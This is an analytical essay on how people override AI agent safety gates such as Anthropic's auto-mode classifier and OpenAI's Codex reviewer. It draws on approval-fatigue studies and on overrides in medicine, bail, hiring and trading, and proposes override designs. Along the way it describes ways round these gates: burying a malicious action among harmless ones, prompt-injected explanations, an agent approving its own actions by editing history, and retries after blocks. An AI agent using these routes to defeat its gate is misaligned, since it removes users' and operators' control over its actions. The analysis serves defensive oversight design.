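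This amounts to a gate with no bypass and a perfect catch rate, so the outcome depended on people's decisions. They approved 142 of the 308 overreaching requests, or 46.1%, which left an effective catch rate of 53.9%. Another 34 participants judged all 18 actions without the model's help and approved 40.3% of the same overreaching requests. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the model's accurate selection made people refuse more.

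Some overreaching actions are not dangerous. Participants with the model reviewer approved 84% of requests to call the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would mind. Without that item, their approval rate falls to about 40%. They had been told that the assistant would ask when it was "unsure", which is a much weaker warning than a denial. Their decisions also had no real consequences.

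What people say in advance also does not reliably predict what they will approve. A third group in Yan's study set standing rules before the day began, and many of these rules sent decisions back to them as prompts. The overreaching actions that came back this way included 56 that participants had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of these. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

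The information on the screen strongly affects how often people approve unsafe requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, but the file contains raw invoice data that the user wanted kept private. Participants who saw a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the command reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original restriction and a full log reduced it to 32.5%. When the same facts were organised around a statement of the action's overall effect, the approval rate was 24.2%. Each version had only 20 participants, and the last improvement could be due to chance.

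The table applies each approval rate to a gate that catches 89% of dangerous actions when there is no bypass. It treats each approved request as an override, although none of these studies observed overrides directly.

| Study and situation | Unsafe or unwanted requests approved | Effective catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one dangerous prompt among routine ones | 85.4% of those the classifier blocked | 13% |
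| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 55.0% | 40% |
| Yan, after a model's referral | 46.1% | 48% |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 32.5% | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, statement of the effect | 24.2% | 67% |

Even in the best case, overrides would undo about a quarter of the gate's catches. The displays in current products are probably closer to those in the upper rows. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and deployed systems, most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line.

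The studies also differ in how often danger appeared. Half of the requests in Hossain's study were unsafe, but Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous prompt in a whole session. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) describes a browser game whose players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats. Across 409,000 decisions, the average player missed one threat in three, but players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands. They knew the game was testing their vigilance, and many presumably had some interest in security. Still, the contrast with Anthropic's testers, who approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, suggests that people can often recognize a dangerous command but miss it because they aren't looking for one.

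### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that sets in when people answer many similar prompts. In Anthropic's study, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. If the dangerous prompt was not placed at random, part of this decline could reflect differences between people, since those who reach 50 prompts quickly may read the least. But the decline fits older research, summarised in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which found that people pay less attention to a warning each time it is repeated.

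*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to the harm in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had enabled automatic approval, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that did not make the effect clear, such as one to run a setup script. Some reports involved both. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often review fails.

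People also approve without reading for reasons other than fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval can come from habit or pressure to deliver work, and warns tool makers against treating it as a sign of trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often, but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them have apparently shifted their attention from approving each action to deciding when to interrupt.

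Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models the consequences for a gate that refers actions to a person. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ prompts is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of prompts a person can handle before attention begins to slip. With C at 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 prompts, catches half of the dangerous actions at the 50th and bottoms out at 20% from the 65th. Turan ran this model on 125 hand-labelled actions. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of the actions let 42% through. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by surrounding one malicious action with harmless ones. When a cautious gate referred 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. When the gate referred 26%, the same attack always failed.

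These results follow from the assumed curve, as Turan acknowledges, and do not describe real reviewers. The tester study supports the downward slope but not the starting point. Testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session, when they had seen few prompts, and the miss rate rose by about 12 percentage points later. They may have brought habits from earlier work, but shorter sessions alone would not have made them good reviewers.

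Fatigue also matters when Claude Code returns to manual approval, which it does after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic intended this as a safeguard against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want, but it sends the sessions with the most warning signs to the kind of reviewer who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. OpenAI stops the agent's run automatically after repeated denials, which protects the system even if the user is inattentive.

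### How false alarms teach people to override

A good gate interrupts people far less often than manual approval does. At Gusto, auto mode's classifier has denied at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. Blocks this rare shouldn't tire anyone, but people can still learn from them that the gate is usually wrong.

Let p be the share of proposed actions that are dangerous and f the false-alarm rate. The share of blocks that are correct is

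pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

At auto mode's first published rates, about one block in six (17%) is correct when one action in 1,000 is dangerous. With the same gate, the share of correct blocks rises to about 68% if one action in 100 is dangerous and falls to about 2% if one in 10,000 is. As agents improve and propose fewer dangerous actions, a larger share of blocks will be false alarms unless the false-alarm rate also falls. For half of the blocks to be correct when one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the gate could raise a false alarm on only about one harmless action in 1,200, roughly a fifth of the published 0.4% rate.

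If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a new user has about a 39% chance of seeing five false alarms before the first correct block. The feedback users get afterwards also favors overriding. When a user overrides a false alarm, the user benefits immediately because the work continues. The harm from overriding a correct block, such as a leaked password, may appear weeks later, and the user may never connect it to the decision. When a user upholds a correct block, there is no visible result. A user can therefore become more confident in overriding while making serious mistakes.

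The blocks that reach people may have a different mix of correct and false ones than blocks overall, because the agent deals with many by itself. In OpenAI's snapshot, only three of seven denials reached the user. If agents can easily work around false alarms, the remaining blocks will more often be correct. But an action with no substitute may be what the user asked for, and then the remaining blocks will more often be false. Nobody has published figures that would show which is the case.

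### When overriding is the right decision

Let q be the probability that a particular blocked action is dangerous, given everything the user knows. Let H be the harm if a dangerous action runs, and D the cost of delay if a harmless one stays blocked. Overriding has an expected cost of qH, and upholding the block has an expected cost of (1 − q)D. The user should override only if

qH < (1 − q)D, or equivalently q < D / (D + H).

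D is the loss compared with the best alternative. If the agent can reach the same goal by a safer route in two minutes, D is two minutes of work, even if the whole project is urgent. During an outage, with no other repair available, D may be very large. H is small for an action that the user can easily undo.

Turan's cost table assigns 1 to a false alarm, 5 to letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 to letting through one that should have been blocked. These values were chosen, not measured. With H at five times D, overriding is right if q is below 16.7%. When one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 17% of blocks are correct, so a user who knows only that the gate blocked the action would do about equally well by overriding or upholding the block. With H at fifty times D, q must be below 2% for overriding to be right, and the same user should uphold the block even though it is probably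 a false alarm.

To justify an override in the second case, the user needs information that the gate lacked, not just a general sense that the action looks fine. With the best display in Hossain's study, people approved 85.8% of harmless requests and 24.2% of unsafe ones. If people judged blocked actions equally well, and 17% of blocks were correct, about 5.5% of the actions they let through would be dangerous. For the old remote branches, the user could decide in about a minute by checking who created each one and whether its changes are already in the main branch.

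## What happens when people overrule automated checks in other fields

There is little data on how overrides of reviewer agents turn out, but hospitals, courts, trading firms and employers have let people overrule automated checks for much longer, and researchers and regulators have recorded the results. Prescribing software and trading systems are the closer parallels because they interrupt a specific action, as a review gate does, whereas the software used in hiring and bail decisions makes a recommendation before anyone acts.

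### Doctors and medication alerts

Prescribing software checks an order as a doctor enters it and shows an alert if, for example, the drug interacts badly with another or the dose looks too high. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. These alerts are the closest parallel to a review gate because each one concerns a single proposed action and interrupts someone who has work to finish.

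Doctors override most alerts, but the share of overrides that are justified varies widely. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that prescribers accepted 40% of 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The researchers reviewed eight randomly chosen overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 338 of the 496 (68%) appropriate. Many of the remaining 158 overrides put patients at serious risk, such as of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

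*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found nearly the opposite for alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 alerts, and the researchers considered only 85 of 289 sampled overrides (29.4%) appropriate. In most of those 85, the patient's kidney function had only dipped or fluctuated below the drug's threshold. The 40 prescribers who each received more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among the rest. The two studies used different criteria, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they show that a high override rate alone is little indication of whether the overrides are right.

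Whether an override is appropriate matters to patients. Wong and colleagues followed overrides in intensive care and counted *adverse drug events*, meaning harm from a medicine. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, reports that they found 16.5 potential or definite events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. In a regression model, the odds of an event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override (95% interval 4.63 to 7.71). The difference appeared for every type of alert.

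| Type of alert | Events per 100 appropriate overrides | Events per 100 inappropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| Drug interaction | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| Dose | 11.1 | 17.6 |
| Patient's age | 0 | 11.1 |
| Kidney function | 0 | 30.8 |

The row for dose alerts shows that patients can be harmed even after an appropriate override. A separate study of dose alerts by Wong and colleagues found much lower rates of harm, 1.3 after appropriate overrides and 5.0 after inappropriate ones, so the size of the risk depends on the setting. The comparison also can't prove that inappropriate overrides caused all the extra harm, because some of the patients whose doctors made them may have been sicker to begin with. Those patients stayed in intensive care 2.25 days longer.

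### Human judgment against a score in hiring and bail

People who override software only when they have information it lacks should get better results than those who always follow it. Hoffman, Kahn and Li tested this in *Discretion in Hiring* (2015) at 15 firms hiring for the same low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. After the firms adopted the test, 445 managers made 91,000 hires from 400,000 applicants.

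An *exception* occurred when a manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. Hoffman and colleagues divided each manager's exceptions by the largest number possible, because a manager with few green applicants has fewer chances to make exceptions. Suppose 10 green and 5 yellow applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. The manager passed over eight greens to hire the yellow applicant, which counts as eight exceptions. Hiring three yellows would have made 30, so the exception rate is 8/30, or 27%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

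Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Each one-standard-deviation increase in the exception rate was associated with 6 to 7% shorter employment. This was a serious cost for firms where the median worker stayed only 99 days and spent several weeks of that in paid training.

To check whether these managers had unusually weak green applicants, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but who were hired there in a later month. The passed-over greens and yellows stayed about 14% and 12% longer, respectively, than the reds hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. At the firms that measured output, the exceptions did not bring in noticeably faster workers either. The data omit job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because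 a green applicant turned the job down, but the result held in applicant pools with enough greens to fill every vacancy.

Hoffman and colleagues compared managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few, so their study doesn't show whether some individuals are good at making them. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) looked for such individuals among 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. In 37,855 cases, an algorithm scored the defendant's risk and recommended release or detention before trial. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations overall and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

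A judge may override the algorithm because they would release more or fewer people overall, which is a difference in policy and not a mistake. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

Δ = M − A,

where M is the share of defendants released by the judge who then missed court or were arrested again, and A is the share that would have done so if the algorithm had picked the same number of people to release. A positive Δ means that the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate.

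A is hard to measure because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court's rota assigned judges to cases almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The researchers used the trend across judges to estimate how many defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if all of them had been released.

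On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by overriding at random.

These more successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and for similar defendants, but they seem to have made better use of facts that it lacked. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less successful judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, and they detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

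Years of experience did not distinguish the two groups. Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify who belongs to the better 10%, even with an average of about 610 cases per judge.

### Call workers who noticed a faulty risk score

Unlike the bail algorithm, which had correct data about each defendant, the algorithm studied in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) sometimes had incorrect data. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, software gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on government records. If the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to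 skip the investigation. A technical fault caused some database queries to return zeros, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong.

The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using data on 11,802 referrals. Workers overrode 34% of all mandatory labels by not investigating, and 43% of the labels on cases whose correct score was below the threshold. The workers did respond to the error, but they still investigated 57% of the wrongly labelled cases.

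Call workers did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the software had underestimated and about 30% of the others. When social workers visited the families, they opened a case for more than half of those with underestimated risk and 15% of the others, so the call workers' suspicions were often sound.

Investigating a case with a misleadingly low score is like catching an error that a review gate missed, rather than overriding the gate's block. The study's strongest result is therefore evidence that people can supplement an automated check. The study offers weaker evidence that they can tell which of the check's alarms are false. It also compares the workers mainly with what the software should have displayed, so it can't show that they would have outperformed the software if it had been working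 correctly.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers had heard the call, and they had access to the original records, which the fault had not affected, and time to read them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software existed, and the researchers question whether people hired later would do as well. These explanations come from discussions with county staff and were not tested, because it would be unethical to show workers false scores as an experiment.

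The workers and the more successful judges had relevant facts that the software lacked. The workers had an easier task because many of their facts were already in the records. A judge has to predict what a defendant will do months later, and a detail that feels important may have little bearing on that.

### The trader who dismissed 711 warnings

People can also miss the relevant fact when it is in front of them. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based trading subsidiary, Citigroup Global Markets, meant to sell shares worth $58 million. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, which created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The trader checked only one total on the screen. Because a data feed had failed, that total showed minus 58,000,000, which was close to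 the expected number, but other fields showed the true value.

The order system then displayed 711 warnings in a single pop-up, with 18 visible at a time. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks, which no trader could override. The other 646 were soft blocks, and the trader could either dismiss them all by clicking "Override soft warnings" or cancel the whole basket. Reading the full list would have meant scrolling through 39 more screens. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom, and because the feed had failed, it showed only that the system could not find the total.

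The trader overrode the soft warnings without reading all of them. A final pop-up showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Less than a minute after the first pop-up appeared, the orders were entering Citigroup's trading algorithm.

The hard blocks stopped orders worth $248 billion, but the desk had them only for single stocks, not for the value of a whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced a hard block on basket value in 2013, and the FCA concluded that a similar limit would have cancelled every order. Once trading began, other automatic controls suspended orders worth $163 billion. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest at 09:10, and an index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and was fined £27.8 million by the FCA and £33.9 million by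 the PRA.

Two monitoring teams failed to catch the mistake in time. One didn't escalate 284 alerts about large orders, and the other used a system that filtered out nearly all the relevant alerts. The trader, who had dismissed hundreds of warnings, noticed the mistake when a number in a separate risk report contradicted a specific expectation. The report should have shown a positive position of about $1.1 billion but showed a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly.

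Earlier false alarms may have contributed. In a smaller incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader closed the same kind of pop-up and explained that traders often saw it because of problems with market data and price limits. An internal audit in August 2020 had found that nobody checked whether overrides of soft blocks were appropriate. Citigroup had also weakened some controls. In March 2020, because of the pandemic, it raised the share price move allowed before trading stopped from 5% to 15%, and it did not review that setting until after the 2022 incident.

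Regulators investigated this failure because it was so large, and a single case can't show how often traders are right to override a warning. But when one click overrides 646 different warnings, it is little evidence that the trader considered each one.

### Time pressure, feedback and outside scrutiny

More time seems to help, although none of these studies varied it. The call workers could look up records, whereas the bail judges usually decided from a short report before hearings that lasted less than five minutes. The effect of haste probably depends on which choice is easier. Earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review suggests that time pressure makes people follow software too readily. At Citigroup, a hurried trader had a reason to do the opposite, because overriding the warnings was the quickest way to finish the trade. A review gate is more like the trading system, because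 overriding it lets the work continue.

Many of these people also had little chance to learn from their mistakes. The recruiters in Hoffman's study did not usually supervise the people they hired. A bail judge can learn that a released defendant committed a crime but never finds out whether a detained one could have been safely released. The Citigroup trader, by contrast, got clear feedback within minutes and acted on it. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms could improve managers' decisions by telling them how their hires turned out, though they did not test this.

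Scrutiny can change how often people override automated recommendations without making them better at it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but misconduct by defendants barely changed. After the vote, the judges returned to their usual habits.

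A recommendation can also affect decisions by making one choice easier to defend. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. The results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. If so, people may follow software partly to avoid blame, and a low override rate doesn't prove that they agree with it.

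### How selective a person must be

Let v be the share of a gate's blocks that are correct and g the chance that a person overrides a false alarm. As before, o is the chance that the person overrides a correct block, H the harm from a dangerous action and D the cost of delay. Overrides do more good than harm on average only if

(1 − v) × g × D > v × o × H, or equivalently o/g < (1 − v)D / (vH).

The ratio o/g measures how well someone tells correct blocks from false alarms. It is 1 if the person overrides at random and 0 if they override only false alarms. At auto mode's first published rates, with one dangerous action in 1,000, v is about 17%. If H is five times D, the ratio has to be below about 0.96, so the person needs to be only slightly selective. If H is fifty times D, the ratio has to be below about 0.1, so the person must be about ten times as likely to override a false alarm as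 a correct block.

People rarely seem to be that selective. With the best display in Hossain's experiment, the ratio of the approval rate for unsafe requests to the rate for harmless ones was 0.28. That would be good enough in the first case but not the second. For the mandatory labels in Allegheny County, the ratio was below 0.8, if we count a label as correct when the repaired software would also have given it.

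False alarms affect both sides of the inequality. When a gate raises more of them, v falls and a given override is more likely to be right, but people also learn to override, which pushes their ratio towards 1. People need to be more selective when the gate is more precise. For example, if half of its blocks are correct and H is five times D, the ratio has to be below 0.2.

### How far these findings apply to agents

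Users of a coding agent have an advantage over bail judges because they know what they meant. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in auto mode came from misjudging the user's consent, and the user is the authority on that. Many other questions about a blocked action can be answered by looking something up, as with the old remote branches. The user is therefore in a position more like that of the call workers than that of a judge or recruiter predicting someone's behaviour.

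The advantage is smaller when people must judge what a command will do. A user who has let an agent work alone for hours may never have read the code it wants to change. The call workers had practised making decisions without the software, but people who learn to program with agents may not have comparable experience. This could be one reason the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's study missed so many dangerous commands, as could their limited stake in the outcome.

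Except during outages, most blocked agent actions can also wait while the user checks, unlike a sale in a moving market or treatment in intensive care.

The percentages from other fields do not carry over to AI agents. About one in six released defendants in the bail study missed court or were arrested again, so the judges dealt with bad outcomes regularly. If only one agent action in 1,000 is dangerous, a user might override blocks for months without meeting a correct one, and would have little chance to learn what one looks like. It would also take far longer to find out which users are good at overriding, since even 610 cases per judge were too few to find this out about the judges.

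Agents also add a risk that did not arise in these studies. A doctor or trader who overrides a warning is usually defending their own order, while an agent's user often relies on the agent's explanation of why the action is necessary, which may be mistaken or the product of a prompt injection. Auto mode's classifier never receives these explanations, but the user deciding whether to override it has usually read them.

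## Designing an override for a single blocked action

Users will sometimes override a correct block, so a good design limits how much damage one wrong decision can do. Suppose the gate blocked the agent that tried to delete old remote branches, and the user then confirmed that the branches were their own and had been merged months earlier. The user needs a way to allow this deletion without also allowing the next one.

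### From denial to retry in Codex

After a denial in Codex, the user can type `/approve` to open a list of up to ten recent denials and select one. According to OpenAI, the approval covers one retry of that exact action in the same context. A similar command run later needs its own approval.

The retry goes back to the reviewer, and Codex adds a marker to the reviewer's context showing that the user has explicitly approved this action. Because the software writes the marker, the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's claim that the user agreed. The reviewer takes the approval into account but still applies its policy, so it may deny the action again if users aren't allowed to overrule that type of denial.

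By approving the branch deletion, the user supplies a fact the gate lacked, that they meant the remote copies. If the agent had tried to send passwords to an unknown server, the user's approval would do little to address the objection, because sending them would expose the passwords whatever the user intended.

This second review can recover some of the protection that overrides remove. Let r be the chance that the reviewer again denies a dangerous action after the user has approved it. With b, c and o as before (the shares of dangerous actions that bypass the gate and that it catches, and the chance that a person overrides a correct block), the effective catch rate becomes

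E = (1 − b) × c × (1 − o(1 − r)).

Suppose nothing bypasses the gate, it catches 89% of dangerous actions, and people override half of its correct blocks. Without a second review, 44.5% of dangerous actions stay blocked. If a second review blocks half of the overridden dangerous actions again, the total rises to about 67%. OpenAI hasn't published how often its reviewer does this, and the rate may be low because the reviewer's instructions let it approve risky actions that the user explicitly requests.

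### How users word an approval in Claude Code

Claude Code also lists recent denials. When the user marks one for retry, the harness notifies the agent that it may try again. The user can also write in the conversation that the action is allowed, and the classifier can then clear the block.

Anthropic tells users to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" doesn't clear the block, because it doesn't name the branch whose history the agent would overwrite. If a change to an automated build would send a secret to a new destination when it runs, the user has to name that effect as well as the commit.

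Sometimes a clearer command removes the need for an override. The classifier blocks a recursive delete if the target is a variable whose value doesn't appear in the conversation, since it can't check what the command would delete. The agent can clear this block by writing out the actual path.

An approval covers one action unless the user says it also covers later ones. A prohibition such as "don't push" applies until the user lifts it, even if the agent decides that some condition has been met. But the classifier finds prohibitions by rereading the conversation, so one can be lost in a long session if the harness condenses the message that stated it. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

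Relying on the conversation is also risky, because an agent that could edit the session's history or operate the approval menu could approve its own actions. Auto mode blocks both by default.

### How consent spreads to later actions

An override also leaves a statement of consent in the session. The classifier may later treat that consent as covering an action the user never considered. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from this kind of error.

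Suppose the user approves the deletion of three merged branches. An hour later, the agent finds a fourth that matches the same pattern but belongs to a colleague. The classifier may treat the earlier approval as permission to delete this one too. An override that has formally expired could therefore raise the gate's miss rate for the rest of the session, although nobody has published a measurement of this.

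Anthropic's rule that one approval covers one action should reduce this risk, but a model has to apply the rule, and Anthropic found this kind of judgement hard to improve through instructions. A stricter harness would record each approval with the exact command, check that the retry matches, and mark the approval as used. Codex's marker is closer to this design, but the Codex reviewer also reads the user's earlier messages and could draw the wrong conclusion from them.

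### When a standing exception is worth its risk

A standing exception covers future actions that nobody has examined. OpenAI lets users approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. For a one-off action, Anthropic recommends that users state their intent and retry. For a command they never want reviewed again, it recommends an allow rule. It also recommends adding any destination the agent needs throughout a task to a list of trusted infrastructure. After several blocks, Claude Code offers to draft this list, and the user accepts or discards the draft as a whole.

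| Way past a block | What it covers | How long it lasts | Does the reviewer check the action again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved retry in Codex | The exact denied action | One retry | Yes |
| Specific approval in a Claude Code conversation | The named action | One action, unless the user makes it standing | Yes |
| Trusted destination in Claude Code | Data sent to that destination | Until someone removes it | Yes, with the new information |
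| Narrow allow rule in Claude Code | Nearly every matching command | Until someone removes it | Usually no |
| Leaving auto mode | All later actions | Until the user switches back | No |
| Running the command personally | One command | Once | No |

Whether a standing exception is worthwhile depends on how the gate performs on that class of action. Let p be the share of actions in the class that are dangerous, f the gate's false-alarm rate for the class and c its catch rate. As before, D is the cost of delay and H the harm from a dangerous action. Removing the review does more good than harm only if

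(1 − p) × f × D > p × c × H.

If one action in 1,000 in a broad class is dangerous, the harm from a dangerous action (H) is fifty times the harm from a wrongly blocked one (D), and the gate performs at auto mode's first published rates, an exception for that class would avoid about 0.004D in delay per action but add about 0.04D in harm, ten times as much. An exception works better for a narrow class that the gate always blocks, such as uploads to the company's own package server. Even if one upload in 1,000 is dangerous, the exception avoids nearly D in delay per upload and adds at most 0.05D in harm.

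The exception is worthwhile in the second case because the gate is consistently wrong about one identifiable thing. Marking the destination as trusted is a good way to correct this because the classifier still reviews the action. Auto mode also limits the trust to data transfers, so an agent allowed to upload to a server still can't delete what is on it. But the estimate of p comes from past actions, and future ones may differ. An end date on the exception makes somebody check the estimate again, which did not happen soon enough with internet access at AISI.

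### Hard denials and the remaining exits

Auto mode distinguishes between blocks that a user can clear and blocks that no request can clear. The classifier applies its rules in this order:

1. Hard denials block the action whatever the user says.
2. Soft denials block destructive actions such as force pushes and production deploys, subject to the exceptions below.
3. Allow entries, which are exceptions written in plain language, clear matching soft denials.
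4. A user message that specifically describes the action clears any soft denial that remains.

Anthropic supplies one hard denial, which covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination. This is sensible because nobody can take data back once a stranger has copied it, and because a user may have approved the transfer after reading an explanation an attacker planted.

Organisations can add their own hard denials. A soft denial is much weaker, because a developer's personal allow entry can override it. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in centrally managed settings, which blocks the action before it reaches the classifier.

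After a hard denial, the user can still leave auto mode or run the command personally, without the classifier's review. A user can also remove the built-in hard denial by rewriting the list in their personal settings, but this changes the review itself and does not expire.

The user often needs none of these options. Anthropic describes an incident in which an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, which the gate blocked. Overriding that block would have exposed the report, when the user only needed the internal upload to work. In another case, someone asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent chose a role with full administrative control, so the remedy was a role with fewer permissions.

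### What one override should contain

An override of a single block needs an exact scope, an expiry, a stated reason and a renewed review.

The scope of an override should include the command, its target and the state of that target when the user approved it. For example, a colleague may add new work to a branch after the user approves deleting it, even though the delete command stays the same. Tying the approval to a particular commit (a saved version of the code) would solve this, because the harness could refuse the retry if the branch had changed. As a related safeguard for local work, Claude Code checks for unsaved changes before a command that would discard them and passes the result to the classifier.

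An approval should expire after one use, or after a short time if the agent hasn't used it. Codex limits approval to one retry, but OpenAI's documentation mentions no time limit. Without a time limit, an agent might return to the action hours later, after the user has forgotten approving it.

The reason given for an override should supply the information the gate lacked. For example, a reviewer can check "I created these branches and their changes are in the main branch", but not "this is fine". Codex's documented steps require only a selection from the list. Writing a reason takes time, so requiring one for every trivial false alarm would encourage people to bypass the gate altogether. The requirement makes more sense for actions that are hard to undo. The audit trail should include the reason so that others can later compare it with what happened.

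A second review is most useful when the reviewer checks the reason and the current state of the target. For the branches, Codex's reviewer could use its read-only tools to check who made the last commits and whether they have been merged. A second review adds little if the reviewer only confirms that the user clicked "approve".

After the deletion runs, the user should check that only the named branches are gone, because a mistaken deletion in Git is fairly easy to reverse while somebody still has a copy.

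### What should happen after repeated denials

When a gate keeps blocking an agent, either the agent is persisting with something the user wouldn't want or the gate lacks information about the environment. Chance is unlikely to explain a streak, because if false alarms were independent and occurred on 0.4% of actions, three in a row would happen about once in 15 million sequences of three actions.

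Claude Code pauses auto mode after three consecutive blocks or 20 in total and asks the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Codex interrupts the current turn (the agent's work on one user message) after three consecutive denials or 10 within the last 50 reviews.

Both rules detect a short streak of denials, but they differ on long tasks. At a 0.4% false-alarm rate, an agent would get 20 false alarms in about 5,000 actions, so a long session can trigger Claude Code's limit even if nothing is wrong. Codex's limit of ten denials in 50 requires a 20% denial rate, about twenty times the rate in OpenAI's internal snapshot.

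Returning to manual approval can leave the riskiest sessions to the user, who is the weaker reviewer. If users decided as the testers in Anthropic's study did, they would approve most of the dangerous actions that had caused the pause, and a single click would also turn auto mode back on. Users may do better in practice, because the prompt is now rare and follows several blocks, but no published study has tested this.

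Codex's interruption is safer because it does not itself allow any blocked action. It may waste work if the denials were false alarms, and a user can still type "continue" without reading them. A better prompt would show the recent denials together and ask for a new instruction, so the user has to decide what the agent should do next.

When an agent runs unattended, there may be nobody to ask. In March 2026, auto mode ended such a run when it reached the limit. By late 2026, it still blocked the action but let the agent continue. The newer rule saves harmless work but gives the agent more attempts. If the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 43% in three attempts and 84% in ten. The true chances are probably lower, since a classifier that blocks a command is likely to block close variants of it. There is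 still a good case for ending an unattended run when the agent keeps trying for the same blocked result.

### A test of the approval mechanism with simulated robots

An approval requirement is useful only if the system enforces it. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested such a requirement for a simulated robot arm on a mobile base. A separate software layer checked the agent's requests before the robot could act. In spaces shared with people, riskier actions needed human approval.

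The system blocked all high-risk requests that lacked approval. When the researchers removed the approval interface, it blocked none of them. But software generated the approvals at random, so the experiment did not test whether a person would approve the right actions. Perfect blocking is also expected from the design, because the robot accepts commands only from the checking layer. The experiment shows that the mechanism worked as built and that no other check would have stopped these requests.

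The same system did less well once an action had started. It detected 61.3% of the violations that arose during execution, and only 24.8% of those in which a person came too close to the robot. Qin and colleagues explain that the monitor used proximity only in the setting for shared spaces. Rollback succeeded 53.3% of the time overall, partly because some of the robot's capabilities did not support it. For those that did, each attempt succeeded 88 to 92% of the time. These figures come from a simulation whose detection probabilities the researchers chose, so they don't estimate how real robots would perform. But they illustrate why a person who approves a physical action also needs a way to stop it if conditions change.

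### Emergencies: when the gate is down or wrong

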